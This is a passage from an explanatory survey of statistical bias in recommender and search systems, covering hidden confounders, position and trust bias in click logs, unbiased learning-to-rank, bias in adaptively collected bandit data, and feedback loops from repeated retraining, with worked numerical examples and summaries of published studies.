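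Wang and the statistician David Blei published the general theory behind the method in 2018. They argued that if a factor model explains why a person's many choices are related, it captures any hidden confounder that affects several of them. Other researchers have disputed this. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) gives two examples in which several causal conclusions remain possible despite the information gained about the confounder. Wang and colleagues reply that these examples rest on different assumptions, because their theorem concerns the effect of one item at a time.

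*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) shows that a confounder can be present even when a user's choices are unrelated to one another. In a film version of its example, half of all users watch each of two films, the two choices are independent, and a hidden trait belongs only to people who watch exactly one. A factor model then has no correlation to explain. Yet the pair of choices fully determines the trait, and if the trait affects satisfaction, it distorts any comparison of people who watched both films with people who watched one. The trait is unrelated to each film taken separately, so the example doesn't refute a method that considers one film at a time.

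A possible compromise is to treat some choices as proxies, or imperfect measurements of a hidden confounder. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* recommends proxy variables as an alternative, and *Multiple Causes* (2019), which defends the method, argues that some of a person's choices can serve as proxies when estimating the effects of others. For instance, whether a user watches other westerns may reveal a taste that affects both whether they choose a new one and how they rate it. The analyst then has to know which choices do not themselves affect the outcome.

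In *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2021) correct for the confounder without measuring it. They assume that an item affects a user's preference only through its fixed features, such as brand, colour or memory size, and that moods, weather and other hidden factors do not change those features. They then use a formula called the front-door adjustment to combine the effect of the item on its features with the effect of the features on preference. Their model outperformed the alternatives they tested on three datasets.

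The formula requires every combination of item and features to occur in the data. This condition fails because a particular laptop always has the same features, so the model has to rely on other items with similar features. The assumption about preferences also fails if people want the laptop for a reason not in the feature list, such as a friend having bought one.

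## Separating relevance from position in click data

Search engines learn mainly from clicks, and people click more often on results near the top of the page, partly because they never look at the rest. Researchers call this *position bias*. A click shows that a user looked at a result and chose to open it, but a missing click could mean that the user rejected the result or never saw it. A click log therefore lacks users' opinions of some results and doesn't show which ones.

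Most corrections start from the *examination model*, which splits the probability of a click into two factors:

P(click) = P(user looks at the position) × P(result is relevant)

The first factor, the probability that the user looks at the result, depends only on the position. The second, the probability that the result is relevant, depends only on the query and the result. "Relevant" here means that the user would click on the result after looking at it. The probability of looking is the propensity, because users reveal an opinion of a result only if they look at it.

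### Swapping results to measure position bias

Suppose a search engine shows result x first to half of the users who enter a query and second to the other half, chosen at random. 30% of users click on x in position 1, and 15% click on it in position 2. The result is equally relevant to both halves, so users must look at position 2 half as often as position 1. A click in position 2 therefore counts as two clicks in position 1.

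| | Clicks in position 1 | Clicks in position 2 | Clicks in position 3 | Estimate for position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result x | 30% | 15% | | 30% |
| Result y | | 20% | | 40% |
| Result z | | | 9% | unknown |

Result y has appeared only in position 2, where 20% of users clicked on it. In position 1, 40% would click on it, compared with the 30% who click on x there. So y is more relevant than x, even though its recorded click rate is lower.

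Result z has appeared only in position 3, and no other result has appeared there. If users look at position 3 45% as often as position 1, z would be clicked 20% of the time in position 1 and belongs below x. If they look at it 18% as often, z would be clicked 50% of the time and belongs above y. Even if we assume that users look at position 3 no more often than position 2, the estimate for z could be any value from 18% up.

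Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, measured position bias in this way on a live search engine for scientific articles. The experiment ran for seven days:

1. Before showing a page of results, the engine exchanged the top result with the result in a randomly chosen position from 1 to 21.
2. For each position, the researchers calculated how often users clicked on the result that would normally have been first.
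3. They divided this by its click rate in position 1, and smoothed the ratios using the overall click rate in each position.

The smallest ratio was about 0.12. These ratios don't show how often users look at position 1 itself, but ranking results doesn't require that number, since it would scale every estimate equally.

Swaps must be random for the ratio to measure attention. If the engine shows x first to users who are likely to want it and second to everyone else, some of the gap between 30% and 15% is due to relevance. The experiment also needs enough clicks to estimate the ratio precisely. With 1,000 displays of x in each position, the standard error of the ratio of 0.5 would be about 0.045. Lower positions need more displays because they get fewer clicks.

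Showing a worse result at the top harms users, though less than shuffling whole pages does. The swaps don't have to happen half of the time, and *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) proposes a method, known as intervention harvesting, that needs no extra swaps. Companies often compare several ranking systems in live tests, and these systems put the same result in different positions. If the company assigned users to the systems at random, those differences work like swaps.

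### Learning from weighted clicks

Joachims and colleagues use the measured ratios to train a ranking system. They want relevant results to be as high on the page as possible, so they minimise the sum of the positions of the relevant results. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates this sum from clicks:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ (position in the new ranking) / p(position in the logged ranking)

The sum runs over all clicks in n searches, and p is the probability that the user looks at the clicked result. Results without a click add nothing, so there is no need to determine why a click is missing. The method only requires that users look at each position where the log has a relevant result at least some of the time.

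Suppose the engine in the example ran 1,000 searches with x first and y second, and recorded 300 clicks on x and 200 on y. Each click on y has a weight of 2.

| New ranking | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| x first, y second | 300 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 700 | 300 × 1 + 400 × 2 = 1,100 |
| y first, x second | 200 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 800 | 400 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 1,000 |

Without weights, the smaller sum is for the ranking the engine already uses. With weights, it is for the correct one.

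Users also click by mistake. If they click the relevant results they look at with one probability and the irrelevant ones with a lower probability, the estimated sums are wrong, but the best ranking still has the smallest sum on average. The mistaken clicks add the same amount for every ranking, because the positions on a page always add up to the same total.

Joachims and colleagues applied the weights to SVM-Rank, a standard method that learns how much each feature of a query and a result should count. They first tested it on clicks simulated from a Yahoo! dataset with expert ratings. The simulated users had a 10% chance of looking at position 10, and about a third of clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted system approached the quality of a system trained on all the expert ratings, while the unweighted system hardly improved. The weighted system did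 worse than the unweighted one on small datasets, but capping the weights reduced this disadvantage.

They then trained the system on about 7,200 real clicks collected over 21 days from the search engine for scientific articles. The trained system performed significantly better than the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live test that mixed results from both on the same page.

### When relevance is recoverable from clicks

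Result z shows that a log can lack the information to compare two results. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact condition under which a log has this information. The condition uses a graph with one node for each position, in which an edge joins two positions if at least one item has appeared in both. Under the examination model, relevance can be recovered up to a constant factor if and only if this graph is connected, meaning that there is a path between any two positions. The constant factor doesn't affect the order of the results.

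The proof compares the truth with a model that fits all the click rates. If an item has appeared in two positions, its relevance is the same in both, so the model's estimates of how often users look at those positions must be wrong by the same factor. This factor carries over along every path in the graph, so if the graph is connected, all positions share one factor, and therefore all items share one too. If the graph has two separate parts, we can double the relevance of every item in one part and halve the probability that users look at that part's positions. The predicted clicks stay the same, but comparisons between the two parts change.

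In the example, x connects positions 1 and 2, while position 3 is isolated. Suppose y had also been shown in position 3, with a click rate of 10%. Since y would get 40% in position 1, users look at position 3 a quarter as often as position 1. Result z would then get 9% / 0.25 = 36% in position 1, which puts it between x and y.

A model can predict clicks perfectly and still get relevance wrong. Chen and colleagues trained three standard correction methods on a simulated log whose ten positions formed two separate groups. All three predicted click rates almost without error, but their relevance estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.58 to 0.83, and more clicks did not improve the estimates.

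They propose two repairs:

- *Node intervention* shows an item from one group of positions in a position from another group and collects clicks on it there. A log with K separate groups needs only K − 1 such swaps. The method chooses the item and positions that should give the most precise comparison, which favours items and positions with many clicks.
- *Node merging* requires no new data. It assumes that users look equally often at two positions from different groups, ideally neighbouring ones, and so connects the groups.

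In the simulation with two groups, a single swap raised the correlations to between 0.98 and 1.00, and merging raised them to 0.975. Merging works less well when the positions differ more. In the example, merging positions 2 and 3 would put z at 9% / 0.5 = 18%, well below x, although z's true figure is 36%.

Position is often not the only thing that affects whether users look at a result. A picture or a large box may attract attention, for instance, and a model that takes this into account needs a separate node for each combination of position and result type. Chen and colleagues checked the graph of TianGong-ST, a large public log of real web searches:

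| What the model takes into account | Separate groups |
|---|---|
| Position only | 1 |
| Position and the second part of the result-type code | 87 |
| Position and the first part of the code | 1,106 |
| Position and the full code (20,704 combinations) | 2,900 |

When the model of attention includes only position, the graph is connected because some queries recur with their results in a different order. Adding detail can make the model more realistic, but here it makes relevance impossible to recover without a further assumption. Swapping results can't always solve this, because an operator can't easily show a video as a text result. Merging is still possible but may help only a little. On two datasets with 5,000 simulated types of context, it raised a standard ranking score from 0.741 to 0.745 and from 0.682 to 0.684.

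### Two-tower models

Many companies don't measure position bias separately. They train a *two-tower model*, which consists of two neural networks. The relevance tower receives features of the query and the result, and the bias tower receives the position and sometimes other information, such as the type of device. The model adds their outputs and converts the sum into a click probability:

P(click) = σ(bias(position) + relevance(features))

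Here σ is the logistic function. After training, the company uses only the relevance tower to rank results. YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex have all used models of this kind.

The model has the same problem as the examination model, except that the ambiguity is an added constant rather than a multiplied factor. If no item appears in more than one position, adding any number to the relevance of all items in a position and subtracting it from that position's bias leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that the connectivity theorem applies here too. They also prove that swaps are unnecessary if items with similar features appear in different positions and the relevance tower gives similar items similar scores.

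Suppose no other result in the example has ever appeared in position 3, but a result very similar to z has appeared in position 2, where users clicked it 18% of the time. If the two are about equally relevant, users look at position 3 half as often as position 2, and therefore a quarter as often as position 1. This gives the same 36% for z as before.

The more features a model has, the less likely two items are to resemble each other in all of them. A very flexible network can also give quite different scores to nearly identical items. Fewer features or a simpler network make it easier to link positions, but the model may then describe users badly. Extra inputs to the bias tower also make linking harder. For example, five positions, three types of content and two types of device give 30 combinations to connect.

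### Why a better logging policy can make the model worse

In 2023, Yunan Zhang and colleagues reported that two-tower models rank results worse when the system that collected the clicks, called the logging policy, was better. This is a problem for companies, which keep improving their systems and then train new models on the clicks. The researchers attributed the effect to confounding. A good logging policy puts relevant results at the top, so position predicts relevance. The bias tower can then learn some of the relevance from position, and the relevance tower learns too little. One remedy they proposed is *dropout*, which randomly switches off the bias tower's output during training so that the model can't rely on it too much.

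Hager and colleagues object that the model receives both the position and the features, so it already adjusts for the connection between them. Their first alternative explanation is a lack of identification. In the simulations that showed the decline, the logging policy always put each result in the same position. But identification depends on whether a graph is connected, which is a yes-or-no condition, so it doesn't easily explain why models get worse gradually.

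Their second explanation is misspecification, meaning that the model can't represent how users behave. They prove that the logging policy has no effect on a two-tower model that is identified and can represent the true click probabilities. The policy determines only how much each pair of result and position counts in training, and parameters that predict every pair correctly are the best ones whatever the weights. When no such parameters exist, training has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the policy affects which errors matter most.

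For example, suppose a news search engine puts recent articles first and old ones second, users look at both positions equally often, and they click on 60% of recent articles and 20% of old ones. A model that doesn't include the articles' age attributes the whole gap to position, so it overestimates both position bias and how relevant old articles are.

Age is an unmeasured confounder here, in the sense used in earlier sections, so the two explanations partly overlap. They disagree about a model that has every feature the logging policy used. Zhang and colleagues' account implies that confounding would still harm such a model, while Hager and colleagues' proof implies that it would not, as long as the model is also identified and flexible enough.

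According to Hager and colleagues, a flaw of this kind explains the 2023 results. Zhang and colleagues had simulated a good logging policy by sorting results by expert ratings. The features in the data can't fully predict those ratings, so the simulated policy used information that the model could not learn. Hager and colleagues reproduced the decline with this set-up, but it became much smaller when they replaced the ratings with the predictions of a neural network trained on the same features.

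They also simulated a million search sessions based on Bing data, varying how often the logging policy showed a random ranking. Models that could represent the simulated users recovered the true position bias. The model with one relevance parameter per item needed some random rankings to do this, but models that used features succeeded even when the policy never randomised. Models that could not represent the users were wrong in every case, and more so when the policy randomised less. A policy that put the worst results at the top did as much harm as a good one, so the harm comes from placing results unevenly, not from the quality of the ranking.

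Hager and colleagues suggest weighting each case by one divided by the probability that the policy would put that result in that position. These weights correct for where the policy puts results, whereas the weights of Joachims and colleagues correct for where users look. In the simulations, Hager and colleagues' weights removed the influence of the policy but not the error from using the wrong model. They didn't help when the policy never randomised, because most results then had no chance of appearing in any other position. It is better to fix the model, and the researchers advise companies to check whether its click prediction errors are related to where the policy places results.

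### Tests on Baidu's search log

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated clicks. The Chinese search engine Baidu has released a log of 1.2 billion real search sessions from April 2022, with expert ratings for about 397,000 query-document pairs. In tests published with the data, four correction methods trained on the log did no better overall than a model that ignored position bias.

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the test more carefully. They noticed that a random ranking scored higher than every model in the original experiment, and that more than 20% of the documents in the log were placeholders without useful content. After removing these, they trained models on 1.8 million sessions with 11.7 million query-document pairs. They compared six correction methods with three uncorrected ones and tuned the settings of each.

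The first step was to check that there was a position bias to correct. Three versions of intervention harvesting, which use documents that appeared in several positions, gave similar estimates of this bias to a method that compares documents with similar features. All four showed that users give much more attention to the top of the page.

The table gives results for models that predict each click separately, using features from a language model that Hager and colleagues had trained on the log. The ranking score uses expert ratings of the top ten documents and gives less weight to lower positions. Regression-EM, the third method, repeatedly estimates the probability that a user looked at each unclicked document and retrains the model with these estimates.

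| | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| Two-tower model | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| Regression-EM | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 7.44 | 0.214 |

All three corrections improved click predictions. Two also produced small gains in ranking that were not statistically significant, while the third, weighting, made the ranking significantly worse. The training method mattered more than the correction. Uncorrected models that learned to compare the documents on a page scored 7.84 or 8.23, depending on the method, and adding a correction changed these scores by less than 0.05.

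Training language models from scratch gave larger but inconsistent differences. Among models that predicted each click separately, the two-tower version raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, while weighting lowered it to 6.30. The best of the six language models compared whole pages, used no correction, and scored 8.48.

Better click prediction need not lead to a better ranking, because a model can improve its predictions just by learning that users rarely click on low positions. This knowledge doesn't change the order in which it would rank the documents. But it doesn't explain why correcting a strong bias helped so little, and Hager and colleagues consider several other reasons:

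- *Wrong model of users.* People may behave in more complicated ways than the examination model assumes. Earlier simulations suggest, however, that a correction for position should still help somewhat in that case.
- *No connection between positions.* This is unlikely, since four estimates of the bias agreed.
- *Different data in training and testing.* The models learned from the ten documents that Baidu showed, while the experts also rated documents from much further down the list of candidates. Only 12.7% of the rated queries occurred in the training data.
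- *A strong logging policy.* Baidu's own ranking may already be so good that clicks add little.
- *Disagreement between users and experts.* People who click may want something different from what the experts consider relevant.

The last reason has some support. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores how well the words of a query match a document, outscored every model trained on clicks, with a ranking score of 9.54. Even with the BM25 score as an input, the best of these models reached only 7.81. Training on clicks apparently led them away from what the experts valued. The test therefore doesn't show whether the corrections made the results better for users, which would require a live experiment.

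de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, used the same log to test the confounding explanation. They trained a model to predict the position of each document from its features, which gave them an approximation of Baidu's ranking. This approximation was better than a random order, so the condition for confounding was met. They then compared several models on the expert ratings, using a ranking score that has a maximum of 1:

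| | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.317 |
| Approximation of Baidu's ranking | 0.353 |
| No correction | 0.366 |
| Two-tower model | 0.375 |
| Two-tower model with dropout | 0.369 |
| Two-tower model with an adjustment for the logging policy | 0.366 |
| Model trained on expert ratings | 0.539 |

Neither remedy for confounding improved the two-tower model, and both returned its performance to about that of a model with no correction. If confounding were the explanation, the two-tower model should also have done worse on queries that Baidu's approximate ranking handled well, but it did not. These results are evidence against confounding, but the test was fairly weak, because the approximate ranking was only slightly better than a random one by the expert ratings, and de Haan and Hager did not try the other remedy that Zhang and colleagues had proposed. The model trained on expert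 ratings shows that the features contain far more information about the experts' judgements than the other models learned from clicks.

### Clicks based on trust

Users may also click on the first result because they trust the search engine, whatever the result is. This *trust bias* violates the examination model, in which position affects only whether users look. Suppose everyone looks at both of the first two positions, but 15% of users click on whatever is first. If result x interests another 15%, then 30% of users click on it in position 1 and 15% in position 2, the same figures as in the original example. Under the examination model, a click in position 2 would again count double. Now suppose result y interests 3% of users and has appeared only in position 1, where 18% click on it, while result z interests 5% and has appeared only in position 2. The correction doubles z's click rate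 to 10%, which still ranks z below y, although z is more relevant.

*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) treats attention and trust as separate channels through which bias reaches the clicks. For each channel, the method estimates how much the ranking scores reveal about whether a user looked at a result or trusted it, beyond what the query, the result and its position reveal. It adds this estimate to the training error as a penalty. The paper also proves that the error measured on the log is close to the error without bias if little information passes through the channels.

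The table compares ranking scores on two datasets with simulated clicks. *Dual learning* estimates relevance and position bias together, using its estimate of each to weight the clicks when estimating the other.

| | Weighting | Dual learning | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!, position bias | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.756 |
| Bing, position bias | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.406 |
| Yahoo!, position and trust bias | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.740 |

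The largest gain came when both biases were present. The version in the last row penalised only the trust channel. The methods performed about equally well when the trust bias was weak. When it was very strong, the penalty was too severe, and dual learning did as well or better.

The simulated users behaved as the method assumes, with attention and trust as the only sources of bias. Weighting and dual learning also did clearly better than no correction on the Bing data, but they brought little or no improvement on Baidu's real clicks. The gains from the penalty may also shrink on real clicks.

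## Systems retrained on data they selected

Most of the methods so far treat a log as the result of a single round of selection. In practice, operators keep retraining their systems on the latest data, so yesterday's outcomes affect what the system shows today. This loop biases simple averages even when there is no confounder, and over time it may change the opinions the analyst wants to measure.

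### Why an item's average is too low

Suppose half of all users would like a certain item. A system shows it to one randomly chosen user, and shows it to another only if the first one liked it.

| First user | Second user | Probability | Average in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | Never sees it | 50% | 0% |
| Likes it | Dislikes it | 25% | 50% |
| Likes it | Likes it | 25% | 100% |

If a system shows an item to one user, and to a second only if the first likes it, the item's expected average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5% when its true like rate is 50%. The system picks both users at random, so confounding can't explain the gap. The average is too low because a dislike from the first user ends data collection, so no later rating can raise it, while a like leads to a second rating that tends to lower it.

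*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that if a system favours items with higher recorded averages, the expected recorded average of any given item after a given number of rounds is at or below its true value. The result covers many standard *bandit algorithms*, which repeatedly choose among several options and learn from the outcomes.

The direction of the bias depends on how the analyst combines the data. Across 1,000 such items, the log would contain about 1,500 displays and 750 likes. The pooled like rate would be 50%, which is correct, but the average of the 1,000 item averages would be 37.5%. If half of the items had a true like rate of 80% and the rest 20%, the pooled rate would be 56%, above the true average of 50%, because better items get more displays.

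*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that these averages are not always too low. The 2017 theorem applies to an item and a time fixed in advance. The bias can be upward if the data also determine when collection stops and which item the analyst reports. For example, if an operator tries ten items twice each, all with a true like rate of 50%, the highest average will be 97% on average.

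### Blind spots

Nasraoui and Shafto model what happens when selection and learning alternate for many rounds. In each round, the system has a hypothesis about what users find relevant, selects items accordingly, collects labels and forms a new hypothesis. The next item comes from a mixture of filtered and random selection:

P(next item is x) = (1 − ε) × P(filter selects x, given the hypothesis) + ε × q(x)

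q is an unbiased random draw, and ε is the share of selections made that way. The basic filter selects items in proportion to their predicted relevance, while the most extreme version always selects the item with the highest prediction. The table shows the selection probabilities for three items.

| | Predicted relevance | In proportion to relevance | Top item only | Top item, with 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
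| Item x | 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Item y | 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Item z | 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |

A system that shows only its top-ranked item can correct its prediction if that item is less relevant than predicted, but not if an item it didn't show is more relevant than predicted. Nasraoui and Shafto compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that fits what they already believe.

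The *human blind spot* contains the items that a person has little chance of seeing, with the threshold set by the analyst. At 5%, items y and z are in the blind spot in both of the last two columns, so its prevalence is two thirds. The *algorithm blind spot* contains the items that are unlikely to receive a label. An item that everyone sees can still be in it if hardly anyone rates it.

If the random draw covers the whole catalogue of N items, every item's display probability is at least ε/N, which is 3.3% in the example. This gives the displays full support and lets the system correct its mistakes. Suppose a service has two films, one that 50% of users like and one that 60% like, and its system initially predicts 40% for the better film. If the system always shows the film with the higher prediction, it will never show the better film and so never correct the error. If it picks at random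 10% of the time, the better film gets about 100 of the next 2,000 displays and about 60 likes, which is enough to suggest that the prediction was too low.

If a system fills 10% of its displays at random from a catalogue of a million items, each item is guaranteed only a one-in-ten-million chance of appearing in a given display. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) weights could therefore reach ten million.

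Replacing the random share with *active learning*, which selects the items whose relevance is most uncertain, would not make the data representative either. Nasraoui and Shafto show that filtering and active learning push selection in opposite directions, but both concentrate on an increasingly extreme subset of items.

Nasraoui and Shafto's long-run result is harder to apply. Repeated learning ends up at a mixture of the filter's bias and the *prior*, meaning how plausible the learner considered each hypothesis before seeing any data. With purely random selection, only the prior would remain. Users' tastes don't affect this result because the labels in each round come from the previous hypothesis. That describes a system trained on its own predictions better than a recommender that receives fresh ratings. Nasraoui and Shafto also extend the model to people who have their own tastes and choose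 whether to respond, but the long-run result is for the simpler version. The argument about blind spots doesn't depend on where the labels come from.

### Logging the probability at every step

Weighting can remove the bias in the 37.5% example if the system makes some random choices. If it shows the item to a second user with probability 0.9 after a like and 0.1 after a dislike, the plain average is 40% in expectation. IPS divides the second user's outcome by whichever probability the system used, counts it as zero if there was no second display, and averages the result with the first outcome. The IPS estimate is 50% in expectation. The earlier proof still works because, once the first outcome is known, the probability of a second display is a fixed number that cancels.

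If the operator didn't log the probability of showing each item and divides by 0.5 every time, an item with a true like rate of 80% gets an expected estimate of 99%, and one with a true rate of 20% gets 15%. The popular item's estimate is too high because the system was more likely to show it again.

Even with correct selection probabilities, the usual margins of error may be wrong. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that weighted averages of adaptively collected data can have very large errors more often than a normal distribution implies. They start from the doubly robust estimate and give each case a further weight that controls how much it adds to the variance. In large samples the errors then follow a normal distribution, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid.

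Many companies update their systems in batches, for instance once a night. Kato and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy*, calculate a doubly robust estimate for each batch, within which the selection rule is fixed. They then average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If two batches have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, they get weights of 80% and 20%. The method needs each batch to be large, but unlike the approach of Hadad and colleagues, it doesn't need the selection rule to settle down over time. It also allows some actions to have zero probability in some batches.

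Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, keeps the ordinary doubly robust estimate but sets two conditions. The system must log the probability it actually used to randomize each selection, after any caps or other safeguards. The outcome model used for a case must be fitted only to earlier cases, for example by dividing the log into consecutive blocks and fitting a new model before each one. Each case's expected contribution to the estimate then equals the true effect, whatever happened before. Saco proves that an interval based on the observed spread of the contributions is valid in large samples, even if the selection rule never stabilizes.

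In one simulation, a system changed its selection probabilities in response to early results, and an analyst calculated 95% confidence intervals for an effect. With 1,000 cases, the intervals contained the true effect in about 95% of runs when the analyst used the logged probabilities, but in 0.5% of runs when the analyst assumed a probability of 0.5 throughout. Under the same assumption, the figure was 43% with 250 cases. It was lower with 1,000 because the additional data narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate.

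Fitting the outcome model to the whole log, including later cases, did less harm. In a simulation designed to expose this mistake, coverage fell to 82% with 250 cases but recovered to 94% with 5,000. In another simulation, the mistake made no noticeable difference.

The guarantee requires the analyst to fix the number of cases in advance, so it doesn't cover an experiment that stops as soon as the result looks good. It also assumes that the system's choices don't affect which users arrive later, which is false if a recommender drives some people away. Operators can check the log by comparing the recorded probabilities with the decisions. For example, among cases logged with a treatment probability of about 30%, about 30% should have received the treatment. A mismatch points to a bug, but the log can be wrong even when the two agree.

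Adaptive logging can also make a system's stated uncertainty wrong. *Online conformal prediction* attaches a range to each prediction and adjusts the ranges after every hit or miss so that they contain the outcome, say, 90% of the time. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ranges can meet this target for recorded outcomes but fall far short for unrecorded ones. In one case, the system sometimes chose an action with a probability of 0.1%, and its 90% ranges would have contained that action's outcome only about 42% of the time.

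One correction divides each recorded miss by the logged probability of the action. It requires every probability to stay above a fixed minimum, which rules out Thompson sampling unless the operator adds forced exploration. The correction greatly reduced errors in simulations with biased selection, but its gains on other data, including the ZOZOTOWN log, varied.

### Recovering original ratings from one snapshot

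Older logs often have neither probabilities nor a record of what the system recommended. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to work out what users would have rated without the recommender from a single table of ratings, with no dates. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions and make five:

1. *The recommender uses similarity.* The observed table is the true table plus the ratings that recommendations produced. The recommender predicts those from the observed ratings and the similarities between items.
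2. *Acceptance is random.* In each round, every recommendation has the same probability of leading to a rating.
3. *Averages stay the same.* Each user's average rating is about equal in the observed and true tables, and so is the overall size of each item's ratings.
4. *Later rounds matter less.* The effect of each further round shrinks according to powers of a single number α, between 0 and 1.
5. *The recommender's influence is limited.* Its effects are small enough that they add up to a finite total.

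Under these assumptions, a *singular value decomposition* can undo the loop. This standard method splits the table into patterns, such as a shared taste for westerns, and gives each pattern a strength. The loop leaves the patterns as they are and raises each strength from s to

s_obs = s / (1 − αs²)

Solving for s gives the formula for recovering the original strength:

s = −1/(2α × s_obs) + √(1/(4α² × s_obs²) + 1/α)

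With α = 1, an observed strength of 0.667 gives −0.75 + 1.25 = 0.5. The loop exaggerates strong patterns far more than weak ones, raising a strength of 0.1 to 0.101 and a strength of 0.9 to 4.74.

Sinha and colleagues subtract each user's average, put all items on the same scale, apply the formula to every pattern and reassemble the table. Then, for each item, they plot the recovered ratings against the observed ones and fit a straight line. The recommender probably influenced the ratings far from the line, and the dataset's score is the share of such ratings.

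| Dataset | Known influence on users | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two versions | No recommender | 0.04 and 0.05 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | No recommender | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | Other users' choices | 0.15 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens, three versions | Recommender | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 |

The method also passed a test on individual items. People are more likely to discover a television series through its first season than its second, so the first season should score higher, and it did for 31 of 40 series.

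The scores are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Wine ratings scored 0.16 and a beer site 0.22, both above MusicLab with download counts. Sinha and colleagues found the high scores for alcohol surprising and suggested that features such as a wine's age may affect them, so the score may reflect more than the influence of recommendations. The datasets also differ in completeness. The first Jester version, which covers only 100 jokes, contains a quarter of all possible ratings, while the largest MovieLens version contains 2%. Nobody knows the true ratings in any of the real datasets, so the tests check whether the method detects influence, not whether the ratings it recovers are right.

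Real systems violate several of the assumptions. People tend to follow recommendations they expect to like, so they aren't equally likely to accept every recommendation. A recommender that finds items users like also raises their average recorded rating, which violates the third assumption. The assumption of limited influence is doubtful for a service like Yandex.Music, where almost half of all listens come from recommendations. Operators also change their algorithms over time, and few of these algorithms can be reduced to a single similarity formula.

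The result also depends on α, which Sinha and colleagues set to 1 for every real dataset because this separates affected ratings from the others most clearly. With α = 0.5, the observed strength of 0.667 would map back to 0.56 instead of 0.5, and the table alone doesn't show which is correct.

They call the true table a "convenient fiction" and present the method mainly as a way to gauge how strongly a recommender has influenced a dataset. Even if the method recovered the table perfectly, it would give only the ratings people would have chosen to enter without the recommender. In the running example, the opinions of the 450 members of group B who are missing from the log would still be unknown.

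### What repeated retraining does to behaviour

Chaney and colleagues simulated the loop with 100 users and a stream of new items. Each user-item pair had a fixed value that was hidden from the recommender. In every round, each user picked one item, based on how high the recommender had ranked it and on a good but imperfect estimate of its value.

The experiment compared four common recommenders, based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices and matrix factorisation, with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had access to every true value. One version trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and ran it for another 50. The other first trained each recommender after 10 rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90.

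They measured how alike users became by the overlap between the items that two similar users had picked. If two people have each picked ten items and share five, the overlap is 5 out of 15 distinct items, or a third. People with similar tastes should like some of the same things, so the baseline was the overlap under the ideal recommender.

After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one and kept growing, without a matching gain in the value that users got from their choices. Users who got less value also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, which a company would miss if it looked only at the average user.

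The simulated users knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so a recommender could add little. This may make the recommenders look less useful than they would be to people facing an unfamiliar catalogue. The contrast between the two versions matters more here, since both were tested on the same kind of users. In a preliminary test, weighting the data increased the value users got and reduced the excess overlap when training was repeated. Chaney and colleagues advise operators to at least log information about the recommender along with users' behaviour, so that analysts can apply such weights later.

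### When recommendations change tastes

In that simulation, the recommender changed what users did but not what they liked. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, drop this assumption. They represent a user's tastes and every item as lists of numbers. After each recommendation, the tastes move some way towards the recommended item:

new taste = old taste + β × (item − old taste)

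Here β measures how easily the user is influenced. For example, if a listener's taste for jazz is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each jazz recommendation moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, it will be about 0.72 after ten recommendations.

The algorithm in the model is a bandit that assumes users' tastes are fixed. If they are, it eventually learns them. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it also learns tastes that change, though it has partly shaped those tastes itself. How much the algorithm explores strongly affects the outcome, and one that concentrates on the items with the highest predictions can polarise users' tastes. Lankireddy and colleagues also describe a 2021 model of news recommendations by Rossi and colleagues, in which less randomness made the recommendations more effective and opinions more extreme.

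These are mathematical models, and they don't establish how strong the effect is in real life. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which people who received film recommendations saw a narrowing range of films over time, and those who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. However, a narrower range of recommendations doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed.

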